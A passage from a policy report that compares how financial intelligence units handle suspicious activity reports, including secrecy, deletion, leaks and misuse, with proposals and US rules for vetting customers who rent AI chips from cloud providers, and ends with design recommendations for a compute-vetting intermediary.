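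Dutch matches contain similar evidence. When a match turns up a transaction that had been in the database for some time, the unit had not thought it worth forwarding until investigators found the suspect in another way. If the suspect proves guilty and the transaction was part of the crime, the unit missed it. The unit could count these cases by comparing the date of each report with the date of the match. The total of 47,047 cannot be used for this because it does not separate old transactions from new ones.

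## Does the arrangement protect the people named in the reports?

When an FIU withholds a SAR from the police, they cannot use it against the customer, but the unit's own staff, a hacker or a later government still could. The customer usually does not know about the report and so cannot correct it.

### Withholding a report and deleting it

An analyst can reverse a decision to set a SAR aside at any time, which helps police. In the main example, the florist's telephone number led to the car dealer only because the unit had kept a two-year-old report that nobody had pursued. But this also makes the protection for the person named provisional. Changes to the rules can also weaken it. The automated search that Germany's unit set up for police in 2022 let police find people whose reports analysts had already set aside, even if nothing new had come to light about them.

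Deleting a report protects the customer from anyone who later reads the unit's database. German law requires the unit to delete a SAR within three years if it has not passed the report on. Canadian law requires FINTRAC to keep reports for at least ten years, and to destroy the identifying details after fifteen if it has not disclosed them. A SAR about an innocent person can therefore last five times as long in Canada as in Germany, even though Canadian police cannot search the database and German police partly can.

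Deletion rules also don't apply to every copy. Police store what they receive in their own case files, and American agencies with bulk access hold the data on their own systems. Banks keep records too, and the international standard is to keep them for at least five years after the customer leaves.

Deleting reports early also has drawbacks. German analysts would not have had the old SARs behind their cryptocurrency case, and early deletion destroys the evidence of how well a unit filters reports.

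### What customers can find out

Banks in the EU must tell new customers, in general terms, that they process personal data to prevent money laundering. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had pressed for this notice, as it recalls in its *Opinion 5/2020 on the European Commission’s action plan* (2020). A customer who reads the notice learns that the bank might report someone, but not whether it has.

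Data-protection law normally lets people see what an organisation holds about them, but SARs are a large exception. In *Human Rights and Money Laundering* (2021), a thesis on English and Swiss law, Akgün notes that a reported customer's right of access is limited. In the United States, the Treasury has exempted SARs from the access and correction rights in the Privacy Act, and people cannot obtain them through freedom-of-information requests either.

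Many reports contain mistakes that the customer could have spotted. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists cites a 2018 review by the Treasury's inspector general of more than 1.75 million SARs and related documents. The reviewers found that 33.5 per cent had an error or blank in at least one important field, and they found no mechanism to ensure that anyone corrected the errors. Most of these faults are probably minor, and the figure does not mean that a third of the suspicions were wrong. But a missing address makes it harder to tell the florist from someone else with the same name, which is a danger when thousands of officers search by name.

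A buffer can protect the people named in reports because an analyst who checks the company register and tax records before passing information to police may notice that the bank has confused two people. Where police search the raw reports themselves, each detective decides whether to make that check.

### The FinCEN Files

In September 2020 BuzzFeed News, ICIJ and more than 100 other news organisations began publishing the FinCEN Files, stories drawn from more than 2,100 leaked SARs. The leak comprised about 2,600 documents, including spreadsheets and FinCEN's own reports. The leaked SARs were less than 0.02 per cent of those that American institutions filed from 2011 to 2017, but they described transactions worth more than $2 trillion.

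The source of the FinCEN Files was Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, the US FIU. She saved SARs and thousands of other sensitive files to a FinCEN-issued flash drive. From about October 2017 until her arrest a year later, she sent SARs to a reporter, partly by texting photographs of them over an encrypted app, according to *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison*, a statement by the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. She pleaded guilty in 2020 and was sentenced to six months in prison in June 2021. BuzzFeed News then confirmed for the first time that she was its source, according to ICIJ's *FinCEN Files source sentenced to six months in prison*.

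Keeping the police out of the database would not have prevented this leak, because Edwards had access through her job. According to BuzzFeed News, officials had gathered some of the records for congressional investigations and others after requests from law enforcement. A closed FIU also assembles files in response to requests, and a file of all the reports on one suspect is easier to leak than the same reports scattered through a database.

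Edwards described herself as a whistleblower. She believed that Treasury officials had illegally stored Americans' financial data and that FinCEN might have withheld information from Congress. Judge Gregory Woods accepted that she seemed to have started with such concerns, but said the records she supplied went far beyond them.

The leak had public benefits that official oversight had not delivered. Reporters found that banks had taken a median of 166 days to report a transaction, although the leaked SARs were not a random sample. Authorities in Britain, Liberia, the Seychelles and Thailand opened inquiries. Members of Congress credited the stories with helping to pass the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, though FinCEN has since exempted American companies. ICIJ has an interest in presenting its work as influential, but the leak still shows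 that confidentiality can shield banks and regulators from scrutiny as well as protect customers.

The people named had no say in any of this. The journalists published only selected SARs, and ICIJ's *What is the FinCEN Files investigation?* rightly warns that a SAR is not an accusation. Newspaper readers may still take a bank's suspicion as evidence of guilt, and the bank is not allowed to discuss the report with a customer who wants to rebut it.

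A hacker would have less reason to be selective. If one copied an FIU's database, the reports that analysts had withheld from the police would be as exposed as the rest. In November 2026 FinCEN took some systems offline after an intruder gained access to what it called a limited subset of them. It did not disclose how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted (Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). A spokesperson said investigators had so far found no evidence of a breach of the SAR database (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*).

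### Serbia's request for its critics' bank records

Serbia's FIU, the Administration for the Prevention of Money Laundering, belongs to the finance ministry, so it has the structure of a buffer. In July 2020 it asked every commercial bank in the country for data on 20 individuals and 37 organisations, according to Cenzolovka, a Serbian site that covers press freedom. The organisations included investigative news outlets and well-known human-rights groups. The unit asked who had paid whom in every transaction since January 2019, which would have identified the groups' donors.

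The fullest account is *Backgrounder on the case of “The List”* by Civic Initiatives, which was itself on the list. The unit relied on an article of Serbian law that requires grounds for suspecting money laundering or terrorist financing. Its acting director, Željko Radovanović, first described the request as part of a risk assessment of non-profit groups. In October he said that the unit did not suspect the listed groups but had no other way to collect information about donations. The Associated Press reported that the finance ministry denied targeting critics and called the inquiry part of regular proceedings. Radovanović's October explanation is damaging even if true, because it means the unit made the request without the grounds for suspicion that the law requires.

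The public learned of the request only because someone leaked it to the television channel Newsmax Adria, which reported it on 27 July. Twenty of those listed reported asking the banks and the unit what had happened to their data, according to Civic Initiatives' *Banks and Administration refer to laws* (2020). By 28 August, 12 had received some kind of reply, and every bank that answered cited the legal ban on disclosing such requests. The ban is meant to stop launderers from moving their money, but it also kept journalists from confirming that the state had asked for their bank records.

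International bodies responded quickly by their standards. In October the European Commission raised the case in its report on Serbia's progress towards EU membership. In November three United Nations human-rights experts alleged that Serbia had used its anti-laundering rules to intimidate critics. The FATF replied to the experts that an FIU's powers do not cover unselective requests to banks for strategic analysis, according to a summary by Civic Initiatives. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that evaluates anti-laundering systems, put the matter on the agenda for its April 2021 meeting.

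None of these bodies could order the unit to delete the data. The listed groups also wanted the unit to join them in telling the banks that it had found nothing wrong. Radovanović had promised to do this but had not done so when Civic Initiatives wrote its account. The groups' concern was reasonable, because a bank that sees a customer's name in an official request about terrorist financing may decide that the customer is not worth the risk and close the account without having to explain why.

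The Egmont Group's chair at the time, Hennie Verbeek-Kusters, condemned the use of FIU powers against government critics in a statement that named no country. She warned that such misuse can be a sign of political interference in an FIU. In Serbia, separating the unit from the police would not have helped, because the unit itself made the request.

### Nigeria's suspension from the Egmont Group

The Egmont Group acted more forcefully against Nigeria, whose FIU sat inside the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), an agency that investigates and prosecutes financial crime. In July 2017 the group's members suspended the unit by consensus, shutting Nigeria out of all the group's events and activities. According to the group's *Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2017), they did so because the unit had repeatedly failed to address concerns about the confidentiality of SARs and of information from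 foreign units, and because its independence from the EFCC lacked a clear legal basis.

In March 2018, BusinessDay carried a report in which an anonymous source told Nigeria's state news agency the conditions for lifting the country's suspension from the Egmont Group. Nigeria had to guarantee its unit's autonomy in law, protect intelligence received through the group's secure website, and report on its progress by the next meeting in June. The EFCC denied that it had interfered with the unit or leaked its information. By then the National Assembly had passed a bill to move the unit to the central bank and give it full autonomy. The members lifted the suspension in September 2018 because legislative changes had addressed their concerns, according to the Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2018). At the same meeting they suspended El Salvador over concerns about its unit's independence.

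Fourteen months from suspension to return is a good result for an organisation with no power over national parliaments. The group had leverage because suspension cut the Nigerian unit off from its foreign counterparts, whose own intelligence was at risk. Nigerian customers whose details might have leaked had no comparable leverage, and the group's published terms did not include notifying them. The members also judged Nigeria mainly by its new law, which is easier to check than whether EFCC officials had stopped asking for files.

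Legal guarantees are often incomplete elsewhere. *Connecting the Dots*, a study for Transparency International by Freigang, Marinoni and Subramaniam (2026), found gaps in the rules for appointing and dismissing the head of the FIU in 12 of 20 countries. They warn that a government can use such gaps to hold back a unit that investigates the powerful. A minister who can easily dismiss the head could also press them to run a search on an opponent.

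### General data-protection law or police rules?

The EU has two sets of rules for personal data, and lawyers disagree about which one governs FIUs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations, including banks. The Law Enforcement Directive covers authorities that process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

Those who think the GDPR should govern FIUs point out that the EU's anti-laundering laws apply the GDPR to data that banks and authorities process under those laws, and that an administrative FIU has no police powers. Opponents argue that the Law Enforcement Directive should apply instead, because every FIU exists to detect crime, wherever the government houses it, and the directive also covers bodies outside the police if the law entrusts them with such work.

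Neither set of rules would let the florist read the SAR, because both allow exceptions for investigations. The GDPR applies directly in every member state and starts from a stronger duty to inform people. But the police rules have some advantages for a person in a database of suspicions. They require authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, victims and other people, and between facts and personal assessments. If an authority refuses access, the person can ask the data-protection regulator to check the file instead.

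The European Data Protection Supervisor saw a serious risk in the different models and powers of European financial intelligence units. A unit might collect data for one purpose and send it to a foreign unit that can use it for another. For example, a report that an administrative unit holds only for its own analysis could reach detectives through a police unit abroad.

That risk led to a dispute over FIU.net, the network through which the EU's units exchange information. Europol had run it since 2016. By law, Europol may process personal data only about certain groups, chiefly convicted criminals, suspects, people likely to offend, and their contacts, victims and witnesses. A customer reported by a bank may not belong to any of these groups, because a bank clerk's suspicion does not make someone a suspect in criminal law. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor therefore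 found that Europol was breaking that law by running the network, and banned it from doing so. The Supervisor suspended the ban for a year so that the units could keep communicating.

The decision gave legal force to a distinction that is easily lost in practice, between someone a bank has reported and someone the police suspect. But it changed only who ran the network. FIUs inside police forces could still receive the same data from their counterparts. The European Commission considered widening Europol's legal mandate, which would have resolved the objection while leaving the same people's names in the network, but instead took over the network. In a separate case, the EDPS (2022) ordered Europol to erase data about people with no established link to crime.

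The EU's anti-laundering package of 2024 moves FIU.net to a new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt. Most of the new rules apply from July 2027. Each FIU will have to appoint a fundamental rights officer to monitor its work, although the officer may be an existing employee and can give only non-binding opinions. Banks must delete customer records five years after the relationship ends, unless an authority requires them to keep particular records for up to five more years. Countries can still choose where to house their units, so the differences that worried the EDPS will remain.

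The package goes against the supervisor's earlier advice in one respect. In 2020 the EDPS opposed letting police give banks the names of people under investigation so that the banks could monitor them. It regarded the one-way flow of information from bank to FIU as a safeguard for customers, and feared that banks would add police intelligence to their customer profiles and drop the people concerned. The new rules allow banks and authorities to share information in partnerships, provided a bank makes its own assessment before acting on what it receives. This may improve SARs, since banks that get no feedback cannot learn which reports were useful, but it also means that suspicion of an innocent customer can spread to several banks.

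### How far secrecy is justified

The main argument for secrecy is that a suspect who learns of a SAR may destroy evidence, move the money or flee. American regulators add that disclosure can deter banks from reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026). Secrecy also protects bank staff, because a violent customer who learned of a report could probably guess which clerk had filed it. It benefits the person named too, whose employer and neighbours never hear of a suspicion that may be baseless.

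These are strong reasons not to tell the florist while analysts or police are working on the case. They are much weaker ten years later, if nobody ever forwarded the SAR and there is no investigation to spoil. Staff may still need protection then, but an FIU could remove their names. A harder problem is that launderers would use any right of access to test whether the authorities were watching them. If the unit answered innocent people and refused the rest, anyone it refused would know they were under suspicion.

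A regulator can avoid this problem by checking the file on the person's behalf and giving everyone the same uninformative answer. It can have an unlawful or inaccurate report corrected or deleted without revealing that the report existed. This would have suited the Serbian groups, provided the regulator was independent of the government. It works less well for factual mistakes, since an official reading the florist's file would not know that the cash came from the sale of a shop.

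Akgün argues that privacy and effective policing conflict less than people assume, because reporting laws that disregard customers' data rights also encourage banks to file unwarranted reports. In Takáts's model, banks file needless reports mainly because they fear fines, so better privacy rules alone might not reduce them much. Reducing them would still protect customers, because a report that was never filed can't be leaked or misused by a later government.

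A mistake is therefore easiest to correct before the bank files a SAR. American regulators helped in September 2026 by reminding banks that they may question their customers, even if a well-informed customer could infer from the conversation that a SAR exists. But banks have no duty to ask, and the statement does not give them a guaranteed defence if they say too much, so cautious banks may not ask.

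## How does vetting cloud compute customers differ from screening bank customers?

Compute providers rent out computing power, including the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2021 the US government has been trying to make them check their customers, much as banks do. But a provider has far fewer large customers than a bank, sees less of what they do, and often has no crime to look for.

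### Why governments want to know who rents chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could get around this by renting the same chips in a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It took the same view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

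Governments also worry about hackers who rent servers and about what the most capable AI models might do. Some researchers fear that future models could help non-experts design biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Training such models takes enormous computing power, so a list of the largest cloud customers would include many of the developers most likely to build them.

Renting out compute also gives a government more control than selling chips. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers and proposed monitoring them instead.

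### What a compute provider can see

Suppose a company in Singapore rents 2,000 chips for 90 days and says it will train a weather model. The provider knows how the company pays and can ask for its registration papers and the names of its directors and owners. The provider also knows which chips the company uses, how they are connected and where they are. It can see the internet addresses the company connects from and how much data moves in and out.

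The provider bills by the chip-hour, and this order comes to 4.32 million of them. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, the company can perform at most

4.32 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

Chips rarely run at full speed, and at 40 per cent of full speed the total would be about 6 × 10^24. Not all of this goes into the finished model, because developers also make trial runs. Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times what training the finished model needs.

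The provider cannot easily tell whether the model really forecasts the weather. Confidentiality terms usually keep it from looking at a customer's code and data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. It can also be hard to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, since both can keep thousands of chips busy. The way the chips are connected can help distinguish the two, and in 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that patterns of network traffic would also help.

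A bank has to guess where a customer's cash came from, but it sees every deposit and knows who received each wire transfer. A compute provider can measure how much computing a customer uses, but it generally may not inspect what the customer is running.

### The proposals and rules so far

Egan and Heim proposed checks only for customers above a threshold, set at about the computing power used to train GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million. Providers would watch for customers reaching 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off any that crossed it without completing the check. Providers would also verify who owns the customer, ask what the computing was for, and report customers that matched an official "high-risk" profile. Warning signs would include appearing on a sanctions list, ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or an order much larger than today's leading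 models need.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run and enforce the scheme. Egan and Heim borrow heavily from banking and describe FinCEN's role as an FIU, but they do not propose a separate office to check the providers' reports before the regulator sees them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) develops the idea of compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, positioned between the government and AI developers. A provider would keep records, verify customers' identities, classify their workloads in broad terms and account for the computing each customer uses. This role corresponds to that of a bank in the financial system rather than that of an FIU.

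The US government's first detailed plan was much broader. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. Providers would have had to tell the department how they carried out these checks (Arnold & Porter, 2024) and report any foreign customers they knew were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The legal basis was President Trump's order of January 2021 and President Biden's of October 2023, which added the reports on AI. The department could then have restricted particular customers, or customers in particular countries, according to the National Law Review.

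The proposal covered far more than AI chips. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it extended to proxy services and to the systems that translate website names into internet addresses. The department seems never to have finalised it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's catalogue of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted but relies on a March 2025 copy of the document.

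The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since worked through export licences. Terms for selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, require the buyer to check its remote users. The applicant must give BIS a list of remote users who are in any of eight named places, including China and Russia, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment of chips. In any of these schemes, that laboratory comes closest to an outside body that checks a claim for the government, but it does not examine customers.

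A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. If the Singaporean company's ultimate parent were headquartered in Shenzhen, its 2,000 chips would be well above the threshold.

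This threshold measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim's measures the total number of operations. Capacity is easier to check in advance, because the provider knows how many chips it will supply but not how long the customer will rent them. The rule also counts networked data centres together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites.

Data centres must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The licence requirement does not apply to systems that recommend products or social media posts. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

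The Treasury, FinCEN's parent department, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but the rule relies on licences rather than suspicion reports. BIS learns about customers from the licence applications and also receives reports from exporters that send chips to American-owned companies in five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia.

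In all of these schemes the information goes to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the restrictions. None of them puts a body like an FIU between the provider and the regulator.

### Fewer customers and more time

FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 banks and other filers. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a small number of customers at a few American providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. In July 2026 Britain designated the first four as critical suppliers to its financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026). The designations suggest that the cloud business is concentrated, but they don't show how many companies rent out AI chips.

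The number of companies affected depends mostly on the threshold. The 2024 proposal set no threshold for its identity checks, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, objected to it. Most of the group's members are small or medium-sized businesses, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). A fixed threshold catches more customers over time. Egan and Heim estimate that training requirements double every six to twelve months, which is 8- to 64-fold growth over three years, so they wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

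A weak filter does less damage when there are few customers. The skilled filter described earlier forwards 80 per cent of criminal reports and 10 per cent of innocent ones. The table shows its results for a hypothetical group of 200 large compute customers, one of whom is malicious.

| | Bank reports | Compute customers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 200 |
| Base rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Total forwarded | 11,400 | about 21 |
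| Innocent cases forwarded | 9,800 | about 20 |
| Precision | 14% | 4% |
| Chance of missing any one bad case | 20% | 20% |

Precision is much worse for the compute customers, but investigators could look into 20 innocent companies in a few weeks. Analysts might not need a filter at all, since ten people could read all 200 files at the Slovenian unit's ratio of about twenty reports per employee. The last row is more worrying. A one-in-five chance of missing a launderer is tolerable when there are 2,000 of them and most of the damage is spread out, but not when the only malicious customer might be building a weapon.

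The small number also limits needless reporting. In Takáts's model, banks that fear fines report everything, but a provider that did the same would send at most 200 reports. Providers may be more inclined to report too little, because reporting a large customer may lose them a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, whereas a bank loses little by reporting a florist. Egan and Heim recommend penalties for providers that deliberately break the rules, to avoid repeating the early years of American bank reporting, when many banks ignored their duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

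Vetting can also happen earlier than in banking. Banks usually report a payment after they have made it, but a customer who wants thousands of scarce chips has to book ahead and negotiate with the provider's sales staff. The provider can check the customer during that time, and can still stop the work later because training a large model takes weeks or months. This advantage disappears if the checks are slow. A check that took FINTRAC's average of 112 days would outlast the Singaporean company's contract, and a customer who has already downloaded a finished model keeps it even if the provider cuts off access to the chips.

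Some harms also happen faster or need less computing power. A criminal can use an existing model for a cyberattack within hours, and Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover running finished models. They also acknowledged that some smaller, specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. A threshold low enough to catch those models would cover far too many customers.

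Finally, a compute customer knows that the provider is checking it. A bank is not allowed to tell the florist about a SAR, so nobody asks the florist about the sale of the second shop. A provider that cannot work out where the Singaporean company's money comes from can ask the company, and refuse service if the answer is unconvincing. This gives an honest company a chance to correct a mistake before the government hears of it.

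### Ownership is easier to check than danger

Two questions about the Singaporean company require very different vetting. The first is whether its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, which is a question of fact. Shell companies can make the answer hard to find, but company registers and bank records can help to establish it. The target of this vetting is in some ways clearer than in money laundering, where a bank must infer a hidden crime from ordinary payments.

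Tracing owners has become harder, though. A new American rule required companies to disclose their owners to FinCEN, and Egan and Heim expected it to reduce the problem of shell companies. FinCEN has since exempted American companies, so a Chinese buyer could set one up to place the order without telling FinCEN who owns it.

It is much harder to tell whether the company is building something dangerous. Training a large model is generally legal, and even its developers may not know in advance what it will be able to do. Measuring a filter's precision and its misses requires knowing which cases count as crime. For compute customers, a government would have to decide what counts as a bad customer before anyone could tell whether a filter was working.

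Egan and Heim's high-risk profile partly avoids this difficulty by using facts that a provider can look up, such as a customer's links to a country of concern. But a filter built mainly on such facts would flag an honest firm with a Chinese director and pass an American group with dangerous plans, even if it identified ownership very accurately.

### Evasion and trade secrets

The florist kept each deposit under the reporting threshold, and a compute customer could divide a large project into smaller orders. Splitting a computing project is harder than splitting a deposit, because developers want their chips in one large cluster with fast connections. A company might still spread its work over several providers under different names, so that no single provider would see the whole project.

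To catch this, providers would have to compare customers, but they are competitors, and antitrust law may restrict what they can share. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. A central office that received data from every provider could make the same comparison, just as an FIU can connect the florist with a car dealer at another bank.

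A financial intelligence unit for cloud compute would hold valuable commercial information. A florist's bank deposits are private, but few competitors would pay to see them. The size and timing of an AI developer's chip orders could reveal when it plans to train its next model and how much it is spending. Cloud providers could also misuse this information, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models that compete with their customers'.

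Egan and Heim warn that industry would strongly resist intrusive requirements, which could also push customers towards countries with looser rules. A vetting intermediary would therefore serve a different purpose from an FIU outside the police. It would still protect people from unfounded suspicion, but many customers would care more about keeping their plans from rivals, and foreign customers would care more about keeping theirs from the US government.

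### Few past cases to learn from

FIUs have more than thirty years of cases to draw on. FINTRAC could publish warning signs of human trafficking because police had already caught traffickers and knew how they handled money. German prosecutors tell their FIU how cases end. These records leave out launderers nobody caught, but analysts can still compare new reports with them.

Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that no established bodies existed to police access to cloud computing. Experience from banking and export controls can help uncover false owners and front companies. It helps much less in recognising a customer who is training a dangerous model, because there are hardly any known examples of such a customer's orders.

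Having few customers makes day-to-day vetting easier but makes this problem worse. A random sample of 1,000 withheld SARs could distinguish a skilled filter from a weak one, but a compute scheme might not have 1,000 customers. If a vetting body cleared 100 customers and none caused any harm, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It could be higher still if some harm went unnoticed or was never traced to a customer.

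## How should an intermediary for compute customers be designed, given this record?

A vetting intermediary would collect compute customers' details from cloud providers, check them and give the government only its conclusions. It could fail as FinCEN did, by losing track of who held its data, or as FINTRAC did, by answering many agencies' requests too late. Guarding against one of these failures can make the other more likely.

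### What "conclusions only" means

In a strict version, the regulator would receive one of three results for each customer. "Cleared" means the intermediary found no reason to stop the order, "refused" means the provider must not serve the customer, and "referred" means the intermediary could not settle the matter and thinks the regulator should investigate. For a refused or referred customer, the regulator would also get the customer's name and a reason code from a short published list, such as "owner not verified" or "parent company in a restricted country". For a cleared customer, it would get only a case number.

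The intermediary would keep everything else. If it traced the Singaporean company to a parent in Shenzhen, the regulator would learn the company's name and the code for a restricted parent, but not that the company had ordered 2,000 chips for 90 days.

None of the American, Australian, Canadian, German or Dutch units works this way. Even FINTRAC, which keeps police out of its database, sends them names, accounts and transactions. The Belgian unit sounds closer, since Penna's *The 'Pre-investigative' Role of Financial Intelligence Units in Recovering Assets* describes it as a "buffer" that gives prosecutors the results of its analysis once it finds "serious indications" of laundering or terrorist financing. But the law then obliges it to forward the file, which contains far more than a verdict. The Swiss unit no longer simply passes on what a bank wrote, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for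 banking law, but its own reports still contain information from the SARs.

The nearest equivalent is an American procedure for finding a suspect's accounts. Investigators with credible evidence against someone send the name to FinCEN, which passes it to banks. Banks confirm any match, but investigators need a subpoena or similar legal process to see the records. In fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, 114 agencies used the procedure to ask about 6,883 subjects, and banks returned 64,259 positive responses. Confirmation alone is useful to these investigators because they already know why they suspect the person, whereas a regulator that received only a code about an unfamiliar company would know much less.

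### Limits to write into law

A statute should state precisely who may receive the intermediary's conclusions and for what purpose. FinCEN relied instead on agreements with individual agencies, and Treasury OIG found that it had never updated any of them. In 2019 FinCEN was still giving agencies access under 32 agreements signed before 2001. These lacked newer terms such as FinCEN's right to inspect an agency, though FinCEN had put those terms in separate protocols. The Swiss unit had a statute, but a vague one, and announced that it read the law as allowing it to send reports to the police as well as to prosecutors, a prospect that CDBF called "perplexing".

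Legislators can widen even a precise statute. The Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act* (2000) names every agency that may receive a disclosure, but 15 later acts amended that section between 2001 and 2024. Some of the changes were technical. Parliament amended the act again in March 2026, adding what DLA Piper's *Canada implements amendments to the PCMLTFA anti-money laundering and anti-terrorist financing regime* (2026) calls enhanced information-sharing powers. A statute still has the advantage that legislators must widen it in public. A statute for compute vetting could also limit any new recipient to information about customers vetted after the change. A later legislature could repeal that limit, but only in public.

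The law should forbid bulk copies altogether. FinCEN had no list of the people who could search the copies it gave to other agencies. Copies also survive when the original is deleted. The danger is greater for compute customers because the data would include rivals' trade secrets.

Like Canada's financial intelligence unit, the intermediary should be allowed to disclose only information on a closed list, but its list should be much shorter. It should also have a written threshold for refusing or referring a customer. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Implementation of the National Initiative to Combat Money Laundering* (2004) found that FINTRAC's analysts had no written criteria for deciding when a case met the legal test. The auditors argued that written criteria would make decisions more consistent and give police more confidence in them. By 2013 FINTRAC had formalised criteria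 for disclosing certain information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2013).

A published threshold helps people stay just below it, as the florist did with cash. The intermediary could therefore publish its legal test but keep the detailed warning signs secret, as Germany's unit may do with its filter, provided outside auditors can read them.

The intermediary should also record why it cleared a customer. Canadian law requires FINTRAC to write down its reasons for every disclosure but not for withholding one, so an auditor looking for cases FINTRAC should have disclosed has little evidence to review.

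### Requests, deadlines and staff

An agency that already suspects a customer should have to name the customer to the intermediary and give its grounds. The intermediary should log the request even if it refuses to answer, and an outside auditor should read the log. By 2013, AUSTRAC had never used its right to inspect its partners' logs. The public learned of the Serbian unit's request for its critics' bank records only through a leak.

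Agencies also need to know what happened to their requests. By March 2004, Canadian agencies had sent FINTRAC 713 voluntary information records, and 113 of these had led to a disclosure. FINTRAC believed the law forbade it even to acknowledge the other 600. One agency told the auditors it did not send records because it expected little back. The intermediary should acknowledge every request and say when it has closed the case.

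Software could make it harder to change the access rules secretly. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a user's device sends encrypted data only after checking that the rules for using it appear in a public log. A cloud provider could make the same check before sending customer records. A government could still publish broader rules, but it could not apply them secretly.

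The intermediary also needs an urgent route with a time limit. Belgian banks that report a payment before making it usually give the FIU one or two days, and the unit can then hold the payment for up to five working days. It used this power only 19 times in 2014, partly because fewer than 1 per cent of SARs arrive before the payment. A compute provider can hold most new orders while the intermediary checks them, so the urgent route would mainly apply to customers already using the chips. The provider could suspend such a customer for up to five working days. If the intermediary had not decided by then, the case would go to the regulator as a referral coded "unresolved", so that it could not go unnoticed in a backlog.

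A fast channel can work beside a slower one. FinCEN has a separate programme for tracing money stolen through online fraud, and in fiscal 2025 its partners froze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million that victims reported through it.

Ordinary cases need deadlines too, but a target alone achieves little. In 2004 the Canadian auditors asked FINTRAC to set public turnaround targets, and it agreed to set targets for telling agencies where their requests stood. The latest audit still found long delays.

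Deadlines are only realistic if staffing grows with the number of cases. In 2024–25, FINTRAC had the equivalent of 193 full-time intelligence employees, or one for about every 3,300 SARs it received that year, according to its *Financial Transaction and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada's 2024–25 Departmental results report*. Canadian SARs had increased about sevenfold in a decade, according to the IJF, a Canadian investigative journalism organisation. MROS, the Swiss unit, warned in its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) that if reports kept increasing, it would choose which ones to analyse according to its resources rather than the risk.

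If providers paid the intermediary a fee for each customer vetted, its budget would rise with its workload. The fee should not be charged for each suspicion reported. Takáts proposed that for banks because they report too much, but compute providers are more likely to report too little.

### Deletion, audits and feedback

Canadian law requires FINTRAC to destroy reports it should never have received, but only within a "reasonable time" after it notices them "in the normal course of its activities". Privacy auditors twice found that it had kept such reports. The intermediary's software should instead delete a cleared customer's documents on a fixed date, perhaps a year after the contract ends.

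Deletion also destroys evidence of mistakes, as it did in Germany. The intermediary could keep a small random sample of cleared files for longer, sealed to everyone but auditors. It would still lose some old records that might have linked a new customer to an earlier one.

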